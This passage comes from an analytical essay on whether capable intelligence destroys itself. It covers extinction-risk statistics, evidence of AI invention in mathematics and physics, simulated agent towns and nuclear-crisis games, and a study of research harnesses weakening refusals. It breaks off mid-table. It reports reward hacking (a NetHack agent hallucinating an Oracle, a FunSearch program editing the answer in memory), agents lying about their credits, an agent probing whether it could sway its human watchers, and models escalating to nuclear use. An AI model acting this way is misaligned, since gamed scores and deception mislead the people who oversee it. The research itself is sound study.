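None of these experiments has destroyed the world. To see what we can infer from this, suppose each trial has the same unknown chance p of catastrophe. If p is 3/n, the chance of surviving n trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, is about e⁻³, or 5%. So after n trials without a catastrophe, we can say with 95% confidence that p is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

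A thousand safe experiments are thus compatible with a risk of up to 0.3% each. Showing by experience alone that the risk is below one in a billion would take three billion trials. Humans will never run any large experiment that many times, which is why the physicists appealed to cosmic rays.

The rule gives very different results for old and new dangers. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 300,000 years, so the total risk of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 100,000 per year, if that risk has been roughly constant. Only 81 years have passed since the Trinity test, and surviving that long is compatible with an extinction risk of up to 3.7% per year from everything humans have invented since.

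Past trials are also good evidence about a new one only if they resemble it. Trinity released about 20 kilotons, so the fact that it didn't ignite the atmosphere was poor evidence about whether bombs hundreds of times larger would.

Observer selection also biases the record. If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would be here to count it as a failure. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes us underestimate the risk of disasters that tend to kill all observers.

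Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance, in a certain period, of suffering a disaster that kills everybody nine times out of ten. About 500 planets escape it, 450 lose all their inhabitants, and 50 suffer it and survive. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only 50, or 9%, have the disaster in their past. Survivors who took this share as the disaster's frequency would estimate 9% when the true figure is 50%. Ćirković and colleagues call the missing part of their history the anthropic shadow.

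In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) agrees that we could not find a total catastrophe in our own past, but denies that this biases what we should conclude from the record. We can see the disagreement as one about whether our survival is itself evidence.

Suppose we think it equally likely that we live in the dangerous world just described or in a safe one where the disaster never happens. We then observe that we are alive and that the disaster has not struck. This would be true of 500 planets in 1,000 if the world is dangerous and of all 1,000 if it is safe, so the probability that our world is dangerous falls from one half to one third. If we instead take our survival for granted, we compare only planets with survivors. Of these, 91% have a clean record in the dangerous world and 100% in the safe one, so the probability of danger falls only to 48%.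 If the disaster always killed everyone, this second calculation would leave the probability at one half.

The ordinary rules of probability favour counting survival as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner who is still alive after a firing squad has shot at him. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. One reply is that in a large enough universe somebody will survive even very bad odds, so the existence of survivors should not surprise us. Whether this reply works depends on whether the evidence is that *somebody* survived or that *we* did, which philosophers still dispute.

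Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using the date when the Earth formed. Suppose that a bubble of the more stable kind of empty space would reach any given region once every billion years on average. A planet that formed four billion years later than another would have to escape these bubbles for four billion years longer before anyone could evolve on it, and only about 2% would last that long. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late in the history of the universe, so disasters of this kind must be rare. Ord and colleagues caution that the result relies on a complex model of when planets form, which might also be wrong.

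Evidence from places where we do not live also avoids much of the difficulty. If a black hole had destroyed a distant dead star, people on Earth could still have noticed, so the survival of such stars is better evidence than our own survival. Accidents that leave witnesses are useful for the same reason. Ord and colleagues recommend testing risk estimates against smaller and more common disasters where possible. Castle Bravo can be used to test how well weapon scientists understood their bombs.

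### Luck or checking

One reading of this record is that humanity has been lucky. The physicists of 1945 exploded their bomb before anyone had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, which they had no control over. RHIC ran for five years on a safety argument with a gap in it. The designers of Castle Bravo overlooked a reaction that more than doubled the explosion, and they would presumably have gone ahead even if its effect had been far worse. The record also overrepresents cases in which somebody thought of a danger, because nobody writes a safety report about a danger they don't suspect.

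The other reading is that scientists have learned to check for danger first and are getting better at it. At Los Alamos, a few people with a strong interest in the answer checked in secret. The collider reviews were public, and an outsider could get a claim withdrawn. People who had wanted to create mirror life warned of its dangers at least a decade before it was likely to be possible. On this view, the Los Alamos physicists correctly calculated that the atmosphere would not burn and had good grounds for trusting the result, so the outcome was not a matter of luck.

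If a safety check finds no danger, we do not learn whether people would have stopped had it found one. In 1974, biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments that they could already perform, and they resumed them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year. This is better evidence that people will stop when they see a danger than mirror life is so far, although the pause was short and the biologists gave up little. Compton said he would have stopped too, but the calculations never gave him a reason to stop in the middle of a war.

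## How far AI systems invent things new to the world

People thought of the hydrogen bomb, the colliders and mirror life. The claim that intelligence destroys itself applies to artificial agents only if they can invent things too. By late 2026 there was good evidence that some could do so in mathematics, and patchier evidence for other sciences.

### New to the maker or new in history

The definition of creativity as producing something new, surprising and useful comes from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), she calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. The claim that intelligence destroys itself depends on intelligence being creative in the historical sense.

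Historical creativity is hard to establish for a language model because it has learned from much of what humans have written and might only be repeating an answer. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the claim was wrong. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, which was useful but not creative in either of Boden's senses.

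### A collection of surprises

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 stories about AI systems that surprised the people who built or studied them. They put out a public call and approached some researchers directly. They count 16 as new, because the scientists involved supplied all or part of the account, and took the other ten from interviews, papers and blog posts. They sometimes asked the scientists for more details. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a model will cheat or blackmail somebody, because they wanted behaviour that appeared while people were studying something else.

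Their forerunner was *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2018 collection published in a journal in 2020. It covered programs that make random changes to many candidate designs, keep the ones that score best, and repeat. In one story, Karl Sims wanted virtual creatures that could walk quickly. He scored each one by how fast its body moved horizontally, and evolution produced tall, stiff creatures that fell over.

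The best-known story in the newer collection is about AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. In 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it made a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line. Some thought the person placing the stones for AlphaGo had made a mistake, but the move helped it win the game.

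David Silver, one of AlphaGo's makers, attributes such moves to a long series of small discoveries. The program plays against itself, tries variations, keeps whatever works and builds on it, millions of times over. During 40 days of training, a later version, AlphaGo Zero, first rediscovered the standard corner openings that humans had developed over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which were new to the world and which human players now study.

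Go has exact rules, and a program can test any idea by playing it out. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that searched a larger space. It combined lasers, crystals and other parts from his laboratory into virtual experiments and calculated what light each arrangement would produce. When an arrangement gave an interesting result, the program saved it and could use it as a part in later ones.

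Krenn was looking for complex kinds of entanglement, in which the properties of several photons (particles of light) are linked. He let the program use two crystals. Each could produce a pair of photons linked in three ways, for example both red, both green or both blue. Two such pairs have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so Krenn assumed the limit was nine dimensions of entanglement. A week later, the program had found an arrangement that gave ten dimensions.

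Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's arrangement, all the photons came from one crystal or all from the other, and the two possibilities were in superposition. This made the photons' origin another property that could be entangled.

After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn realised that the program had reinvented a technique from a famous experiment of the early 1990s, which he had not known about. But nobody had applied the technique to this kind of entanglement before, so the result was partly new to the world. It also led to further discoveries. When Krenn's group counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four photon sources, they got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240, a sequence mathematicians already knew from the theory of networks. Physicists have since used this connection to predict new effects, and several groups have observed some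 of them.

The result had seemed impossible only because of an assumption Krenn had made. The program was not limited by that assumption, though it had no deep understanding of physics either. It could calculate what each part did to light, and it tried a great many combinations.

### Discoveries and loopholes

The same kind of search can also meet a task's stated requirements while defeating its purpose. Martin Klissarov and his colleagues trained an agent to play the 1987 dungeon game NetHack. Its task was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods had often failed, but the new agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts.

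The researchers found that the agent never left the game's first level. It hunted for a yellow mould, killed it and ate it, which made its character hallucinate. While this lasted, every monster kept changing its appearance at random. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the software counted this as success, so the agent passed the test without learning to get through the dungeon.

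No earlier agent had found this loophole. Klissarov's team had used a language model to assess what counts as progress in NetHack, in order to encourage exploration, and they suspect that this led their agent to rarer parts of the game. If so, better search can make loopholes a bigger problem by finding ones that weaker search would miss.

Dharna and colleagues mainly argue that the same search process leads to both discoveries and loopholes. The search tries many candidates and keeps those with high scores. A candidate may score well because it contains an insight or because the scoring is flawed, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

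Researchers used FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, to study how many points one can choose in a grid with many dimensions without any three lying on a line. A language model wrote short programs for choosing the points, and a separate evaluator checked the results and kept the best programs for further changes. The researchers noticed a symmetry in some of the successful code. They restricted the search to solutions with this symmetry and got the largest improvement in 20 years on the known lower limit for the problem. FunSearch also produced programs that cheated, including one that found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

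Whether a loophole counts as creative depends on whose purpose it has to serve. It is new and surprising, and it is useful for getting a high score, but it doesn't do what the researchers wanted. That hardly matters for the claim that intelligence destroys itself, because a dangerous invention has to be new to the world and serve some purpose of its maker, but not anyone else's.

In one of the stories, an AI controller learned to hold hot plasma steady in a tokamak, a type of experimental fusion reactor, by adjusting its magnetic coils. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which impressed the physicists running the machine. However, it used coils meant for another purpose and put the machine under heavy mechanical strain. The physicists feared the reactor would break and asked the AI researchers never to do this again. The controller had no information about the strain. After the researchers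 stopped it from using those coils, it learned to control the plasma safely.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers better evidence of invention than games do, because experts know which problems people have failed to solve for decades, and a computer can sometimes check the answer. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can verify every step.

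Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used Lean to build a test from Erdős's problems. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that 652 of the problems were still unsolved in August 2026, and that Bloom selected 68 he considered both difficult and significant. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. Nobody knew a solution to any of the problems in August, so the models could not have learned one from their training data.

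| Attempts | Solved, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), one attempt per problem | 2 |
| Each of four other models, one attempt per problem | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch AI's attempts | 5 |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 |

The extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra had larger budgets and varied in their setup. Each solution cost between $47 and $1,384, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 in all, or more than $44,000 per problem solved, because 172 attempts on the other problems produced no solutions.

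The test probably understates how often a model can find a proof, because writing the proof in Lean can take much more work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof was 18 pages long, while a later version in Lean took 1.2 million lines of code. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes such results as an existence proof that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics. One clear case is enough to establish that a machine can invent something new to the world, but not to estimate how often machines do.

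To judge how far AI systems invent new things, we also need to know about their failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten more results on long-standing problems at the start of August. OpenAI said each cost less than $2,000, but the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

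### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family represents one solved problem, the success rate would be about 9%. But a family may not correspond to a single problem, and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough.

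Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked OpenAI to also release the problems that the model failed to solve. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model came up with some of the questions itself, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. If it did, the success rate would be harder to interpret, because the model may be more likely to produce questions it can answer. Coming up with good questions would also be a sign of creativity.

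How many of the results are correct remains uncertain:

- About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae.
- OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) relates.
- Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

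OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while other reports credit outside experts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about the ten August results. The Erdős problems in Epoch AI's test are less open to these doubts, because Bloom chose them before the October release and judged that a solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a leading journal. Epoch AI's results page for the test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), attributes many of the 17 solutions to OpenAI's manuscripts.

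Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A correct proof that nobody can follow still answers the question, but it is much less useful to other mathematicians.

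### Disputed credit

Even when a result is new, it can be unclear how much of it the AI system contributed. In September 2026 OpenAI published a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age reports that OpenAI denies this.

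If the two mathematicians are right, humans supplied some of the ideas, though the result may still be new to the world. An invention would be about as dangerous whether a machine produced it alone or with human help. But the human contribution matters when judging whether artificial agents could invent something dangerous without us.

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Japan in which AI agents did research largely by themselves. The agents had different roles, such as proposing questions, criticising them and running experiments. Humans assembled the equipment and set its safety limits. The agents studied tiny magnets inside a diamond, which respond to microwave pulses. They investigated how many calibration measurements are needed to predict the response to any sequence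 of up to L pulses, when only the timing within each wave (its phase) can vary. The agent in charge proved that the answer is exactly L² + 1. For three pulses that is 10 measurements, whereas the original proposal had only shown that 91 would be enough.

The agents then tested the result. The first experiment agreed with their predictions, but two of its controls failed because the signal had drifted. Part of the drift coincided with somebody switching on the lights. The agents classed the experiment as inconclusive, changed the procedure and ran it again, and the controls passed. They measured 40.0 ± 0.4, close to their prediction of 39.7 ± 1.3, while two rival methods predicted zero. This is impressive, although the agents themselves judged whether anybody had answered the question before.

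### A narrow range of ideas

The same experiment shows how repetitive machine ideas can be. Over about 30 hours, the agent in charge rejected 75 proposals because they were already known, illogical, unimportant or impossible to test. The proposing agents could not see one another's work, yet 52 of 56 fresh proposals came from a few recurring ideas. When another agent listed these ideas and ruled them out, nine new proposals covered seven new directions. The repetition could therefore be reduced, but running many agents at once does not by itself produce many different ideas.

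*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites critics who think that training models on people's preferences reduces the variety of the models' output. The paper surveys 24 research systems, mostly in computing. Only 38% of these reported checking whether their results were new, so it is hard to know how many of their apparent inventions were rediscoveries. None of the systems based on language models had an outside test built into its research cycle to validate its findings. Mansouri and colleagues' laboratory may be an early exception, because its agents had to test their predictions on a real diamond.

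Outside mathematics, a system can also have trouble telling whether its results are good. Ding and colleagues cite work on ChemCrow, a system that gives a language model tools for chemistry. Its makers found that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

Dharna and colleagues report that one paper by The AI Scientist, a system that carries out and writes up whole research projects, proposed a way to study "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly begins to generalise after long training. Months later, human researchers independently published effectively the same idea, in more depth and with better execution. The system's idea was apparently a good one, but the paper was one of hundreds it produced in about a week. Some of the system's builders also worked on the collection that reports this.

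### What the stories leave out

We cannot infer how common such inventions are from a collection of anecdotes, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing surprising happened. Dharna and colleagues could have collected the same 26 stories whether one run in ten surprised its makers or one in a million, given enough runs. They also asked for surprising behaviour, especially if it could seem unsafe, so the ratio of discoveries to loopholes in their collection is not a reliable estimate of the ratio in general.

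They conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. The best evidence is that different methods have produced similar tricks. An evolutionary program found that a six-legged robot could move quickly upside down without using its feet, and a reinforcement learner found that a humanoid robot could move forward on its hips. Such tricks are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one method, but these examples don't provide a rate. Epoch AI's test does, because it records failures as well as successes, though only for one kind of problem.

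The stories also contain very little self-destruction. The NetHack agent lost nothing by hallucinating. An agent in a boat-racing game kept catching fire as it circled a lagoon to hit the same three targets, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players. The AI Scientist came closest to self-destruction when it once changed its code so that the program kept launching itself until it crashed, but the researchers could start another run.

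Some systems take risks that human experts avoid. Diplodocus, a program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy, once gave up its entire homeland, later came back to attack it, and finished in a very strong position. It was trained to do well on average, which can leave little margin for error if an opponent does something unexpected. Taking such risks makes sense in a game that can be played again. It would be dangerous for an agent that couldn't try again after losing, but whether that agent would keep taking them depends on how its goal weighs the loss.

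For at least some artificial agents, the evidence therefore supports the first step of the claim, that capable agents invent things new to the world. It does not show that these agents tend to harm themselves. An original invention can pose no danger to its inventor, as when a model disproves a conjecture.

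## Simulated societies and crises run by AI agents

Most of the AI systems in Dharna and colleagues' stories had nothing to lose when a search went wrong. Other researchers have put AI agents in simulated worlds where they can die, fight one another or use up the resources they live on. These experiments come closer to testing whether artificial agents destroy themselves, although the deaths are only simulated.

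### Emergence World

The company Emergence AI built a simulated town and let language models run its ten inhabitants continuously for 15 days. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares five copies of this town. Four of them each used a single model for all ten inhabitants (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used a mixture of all four models. Every town had the same map, laws and starting resources, and the same ten characters, including an explorer, a conflict mediator and a resource strategist.

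An agent dies if its energy reaches zero or if the agents vote to remove it. Energy falls constantly, and an agent has to go home and spend credits to restore it. Each agent starts with three credits. It can earn more by presenting its recent achievements at a landmark called the Victory Arch, where its peers vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give one another credits or steal up to ten at a time.

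The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but Akkil and colleagues gave every agent tools for stealing, punching and setting buildings on fire to see whether the agents would use them. The agents could also propose new laws, which needed 70% approval to pass.

The table shows how one run of each town ended.

| Model running the agents | Survivors, out of 10 | Crimes | What happened |
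|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | The agents passed many laws and almost never voted against one |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Crime was still rising at the end |
| All four models | 3 | 352 | Crime rose quickly, then levelled off |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | All the agents died in about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All the agents died within seven days |

The crime totals come from Emergence AI's own article, *Emergence World*, and are only approximate. For the mixed town, the paper's counts of each agent's punches, thefts and fires add up to 237, not 352. The paper also gives both 28 and 56 as the number of fires set by one agent, Flora.

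Angelo (2026) repeated the paper's main results in a Fortune magazine article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*. The article's account of who survived matches the paper's. Angelo wrote that only the Claude town maintained "order and its entire population". The Gemini town also kept its entire population, but not order.

The agents in the Claude town were peaceful but not especially honest. They sometimes told other agents that they had run out of credits and were about to shut down, when records showed they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages, more than in any other town, although many repeated the same lie to different agents.

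### Violence, neglect and self-deletion

Agents in the Grok town die only from lack of energy or by a vote. A punch cannot kill them, although the town's early violence makes it look like a society that fought itself to death. On the first evening, an agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, who immediately hit back. Threats and a theft followed within 90 minutes.

Crime could still have caused deaths indirectly. An agent robbed of its credits may be unable to pay for energy, and a fire keeps everyone out of a building for four hours. But the Gemini town had about as many crimes as the Grok town, roughly 46 a day, and all of its agents survived. In the Gemini town, 5.3% of actions broke the rules, compared with 4.6% in the Grok town.

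Akkil and colleagues also describe a Grok agent that begged the others for one credit and claimed to be dying, though it had about 15 credits. It could have paid for energy but did not recharge. Violence alone is therefore a poor explanation for the end of the Grok town, and some of its agents may have died because they neglected their own needs.

Neglect is a much clearer explanation in the GPT-5-mini town. Its agents hardly fought, never cast a vote, and explored less of their town than the agents in any other town. Their instructions included a warning in capital letters that they would die if their energy reached zero, yet they did not do what was needed to prevent this.

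This seems to be a failure of competence. Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced systems would try to stay in existence whatever their goals, but these agents were apparently not advanced enough to act on a plain warning every day. Their deaths are therefore poor evidence that intelligence destroys itself, because that claim is about destruction caused by capability, not by a lack of it.

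Emergence AI also reports that an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own deletion after its relationships and the town's government had broken down. In its diary, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

The company does not say which town Mira was removed from. If this was one of the five runs in the table, it was the Grok town or the mixed one, because all ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini towns and the GPT-5-mini agents never voted. The mixed town is more likely, because the company calls this the "Mira-Flora case", and Mira and Flora committed 91% of the crimes there, by the paper's count.

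Removing an agent required 70% approval, so other agents must have voted for Mira's removal too. Mira agreed to a decision that others were already making, rather than deciding alone to stop existing. Mira also differed from the formal agents of Martin and colleagues, which prefer death when their designer makes every reward they receive while alive negative. A language model that has been writing about a breakdown might choose an ending because it fits the story.

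### Few inventions, and none of them deadly

None of these failures came from an invention, as the claim that intelligence destroys itself would require. Agents could invent tools by writing the code for them, and if the others approved a tool, everyone in the town could use it. But this happened only twice in all five towns. The Claude town gained a "phase transition scanner", used six times, and the mixed town gained an auditing tool, used three times. The two towns that died out produced no new tools.

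The simulated town already included the means of violence, so the agents did not need to invent them. An AI reviewer also checked the code of every new tool for security problems before anyone could use it. The experiment was therefore unlikely to produce a dangerous invention, and the lack of one does not show that such agents are safe inventors.

Emergence AI nevertheless sees a "creativity-stability tension" in its results. It considers the Gemini town the richest in ideas as well as the most violent, and suggests that agents built for creativity may be prone to unstable behaviour. If this were true, it would support a link between invention and danger. But it rests mainly on one town, and other measures of creativity point elsewhere:

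- The Claude agents added 32 articles to their constitution, compared with 12 in the Gemini town, and committed no crimes.
- The mixed town published 360 blog posts and public notices, compared with 281 in the Gemini town.
- In the mixed town, a Claude agent analysed 2,110 recorded actions for a link between aggression and scientific output, and published predictions that others could check later.

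Akkil and colleagues also say the Gemini agents' shared stories had little basis in what had happened in the town. Such stories are not obviously useful, so they may not count as creative in Boden's sense. And the town survived, so whatever made it violent did not destroy it.

### Sharing a lake

Unlike Emergence World, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) directly tested whether agents can avoid using up a resource they all depend on. It used a set of simulations called GovSim. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides how much to catch, and the agents can discuss what to do. The remaining fish then double in number, up to the lake's limit. The group succeeds if enough fish remain after a year.

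If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the agents can keep fishing indefinitely. If each caught just two tons more, they would empty the lake in the third month. They would take 60 tons in the first month, and the remaining 40 would grow to 80. Taking another 60 in the second month would leave 20, which would grow to only 40, less than the 60 they would try to catch in the third.

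Most of the models overfished, and even the best one sustained its shared resource in fewer than 54% of its runs. The agents did better when they could talk to one another, and when Piatti and colleagues prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The models seem to have failed mainly because they did not work out the long-term effects of their choices on the group.

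This collapse results from a lack of foresight, which might improve with capability. The models are also more than two years old, so their failure rate is not a good estimate for current models. The agents did not invent fishing, so the game tests only whether they can limit their catch.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied restraint in simulated crises between two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the rival leaders. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

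On each turn, both players go through the same steps at the same time:

1. They assess the situation, their own abilities and their opponent.
2. They predict what the opponent will do next.
3. They announce what they intend to do, and secretly choose what they will actually do.

Their choices range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaces a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate an accident or a misunderstood order. Only that player knows it was an accident.

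In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear threats. In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened the other with strategic weapons, the kind that could destroy it.

| Model | Used tactical weapons | Made strategic threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
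|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step, and a simulated accident turned it into all-out war.

Deadlines made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost every game against both other models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of these games, but in all of its games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out.

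In more than 600 decisions, the models also never chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, from a minor point to complete surrender. They sometimes became less aggressive, but did not give way even when they were losing.

### Whether the models are disposed to nuclear war

Payne's results are alarming if a model would behave the same way with real weapons. But there are several reasons to doubt that they show a general disposition.

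Most importantly, total war did not have to mean self-destruction in this game. Every game had a winner, including those that ended in all-out nuclear war. A real leader would have to expect that retaliation might destroy their own country. A model's use of nuclear weapons to avoid losing a game therefore does not show that it would accept its own destruction.

The models were also playing characters. Payne gave one of the two leaders a reputation for being unpredictable and willing to take risks, and Gemini often cited this personality when explaining its moves. Some scenarios encouraged aggression with a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Claude quoted this warning as a reason to press its advantage.

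Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them. He also ran all the games in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points this out and asks whether the associations nuclear weapons have in other languages, such as Japanese, might make a model more restrained.

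Humans did not play the same games, so we do not know how much more readily the models used nuclear weapons than people would have. In an earlier study that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This suggests that the violence of the game does not fully explain the models' aggression. But the same study found that the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario.

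The models are also hard to compare with history. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Payne notes that this record could be misleading, because we can observe only the crises that ended without nuclear use. Human restraint may be weaker than it looks, and might have failed in a crisis as severe as the simulated ones.

Even with these reservations, the games show that a model's restraint in one situation is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. GPT-5.2 would have seemed unusually peaceful to anyone who saw only its games without deadlines. The results are therefore relevant to the third step of the claim that intelligence destroys itself, which is that inventors fail to hold back, but not to invention, because Payne supplied the weapons.

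### Instructions and company

The agents' instructions in Emergence World encouraged some of their behaviour. Anchor, the conflict mediator, had a role description that called complacency the enemy and recommended "physical confrontations". Blackbox had instructions to take what it could. When Anchor hit Blackbox in the Grok town, it said it would "punch the complacency out". The attack broke the law but was consistent with Anchor's assigned role.

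All the agents also had a need for influence, which they could satisfy by writing good blog posts or by asserting dominance, for example with a punch. The designers told them in the same passage that violence was a crime. An agent that punched somebody was resolving a conflict that its designers had built into these instructions, and might not have started a fight without them.

However, the Claude agents received the same instructions and committed no crimes, so the instructions cannot explain the differences between the towns. The comparison is good evidence that the choice of model matters in this setting, but much weaker evidence about how any of the models would behave elsewhere.

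An agent's behavior can depend heavily on which other agents it lives with. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived among themselves, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town, where they lived with other models. A Claude agent called Kade committed no crimes in the Claude town, but in the mixed town it threatened Flora and stole from it twice after Flora had burned down Kade's home.

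Agents running on the same model did not always behave alike either. In the mixed town, Flora, Mira and Anchor all ran on Gemini, but Flora committed 114 crimes, Mira 102 and Anchor three. This difference suggests that the role, or chance, matters as well as the model, although Akkil and colleagues say that crime rates follow the model and not the role.

### Too few runs and too little at stake

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same general outcome each time, but they give detailed results for only one run. If "several" meant three, then at 95% confidence, three extinctions would be compatible with a true extinction rate as low as 37%, and no extinctions with a rate as high as 63%. Akkil and colleagues recognise this problem and make no statistical claims about which model is best.

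Payne's percentages also come from small samples. Each model had 14 chances to start a nuclear war, counting both sides when it played against itself, so Gemini's 7% represents a single decision.

Another problem is that the agents may not treat the stakes as real. When an agent dies in Emergence World, its character gets no more turns, but the model behind it continues to work elsewhere. Emergence AI reports that some agents recognised that other worlds existed, and that Mira tested whether its public notices could influence the humans watching. An agent that suspects it is in a simulation might take risks it would otherwise avoid, or it might behave better than usual because it thinks somebody is checking. This possible bias is one reason to look at what agents have done in real work as well.

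Emergence AI also has a stake in the result. The start-up develops AI for businesses, and it concludes from the experiment that future AI systems need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning safeguards that people can prove will work. A town that destroys itself also attracts more attention than one that keeps holding votes. To the company's credit, Akkil and colleagues published the instructions they gave the agents and used the town's records to check statements that an AI classifier had flagged as lies. They rejected several of the classifier's labels, including some on accusations of theft that turned out to be true.

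Finally, Akkil and colleagues used small, cheap models rather than the most capable ones, because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. Their version of Grok did not reason step by step before answering. A stronger model would probably remember to recharge its energy and would be better at inventing new tools, but it might not be less violent. Emergence AI has announced a second season of *Emergence World* on its project page, with larger models including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and a version of Grok that does reason.

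## What AI agents at work have done

AI agents also do real work, where their mistakes can harm people, equipment and other computer systems. Agents that do science are the most relevant to the claim that intelligence destroys itself, because they try things whose results nobody knows yet.

### Research agents and harmful requests

Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses a request in conversation may not refuse it when working as part of a research agent. Such an agent is usually an ordinary model inside a "harness", the instructions and software that connect it to databases and tools and let it work in several steps.

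*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four OpenAI models in five harnesses designed for chemistry or biomedical research. The researchers gave each combination of model and harness 50 requests to make a compound more harmful, for example more toxic or corrosive, and made each request three times. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer when the researchers asked without trying to trick the model.

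| System | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
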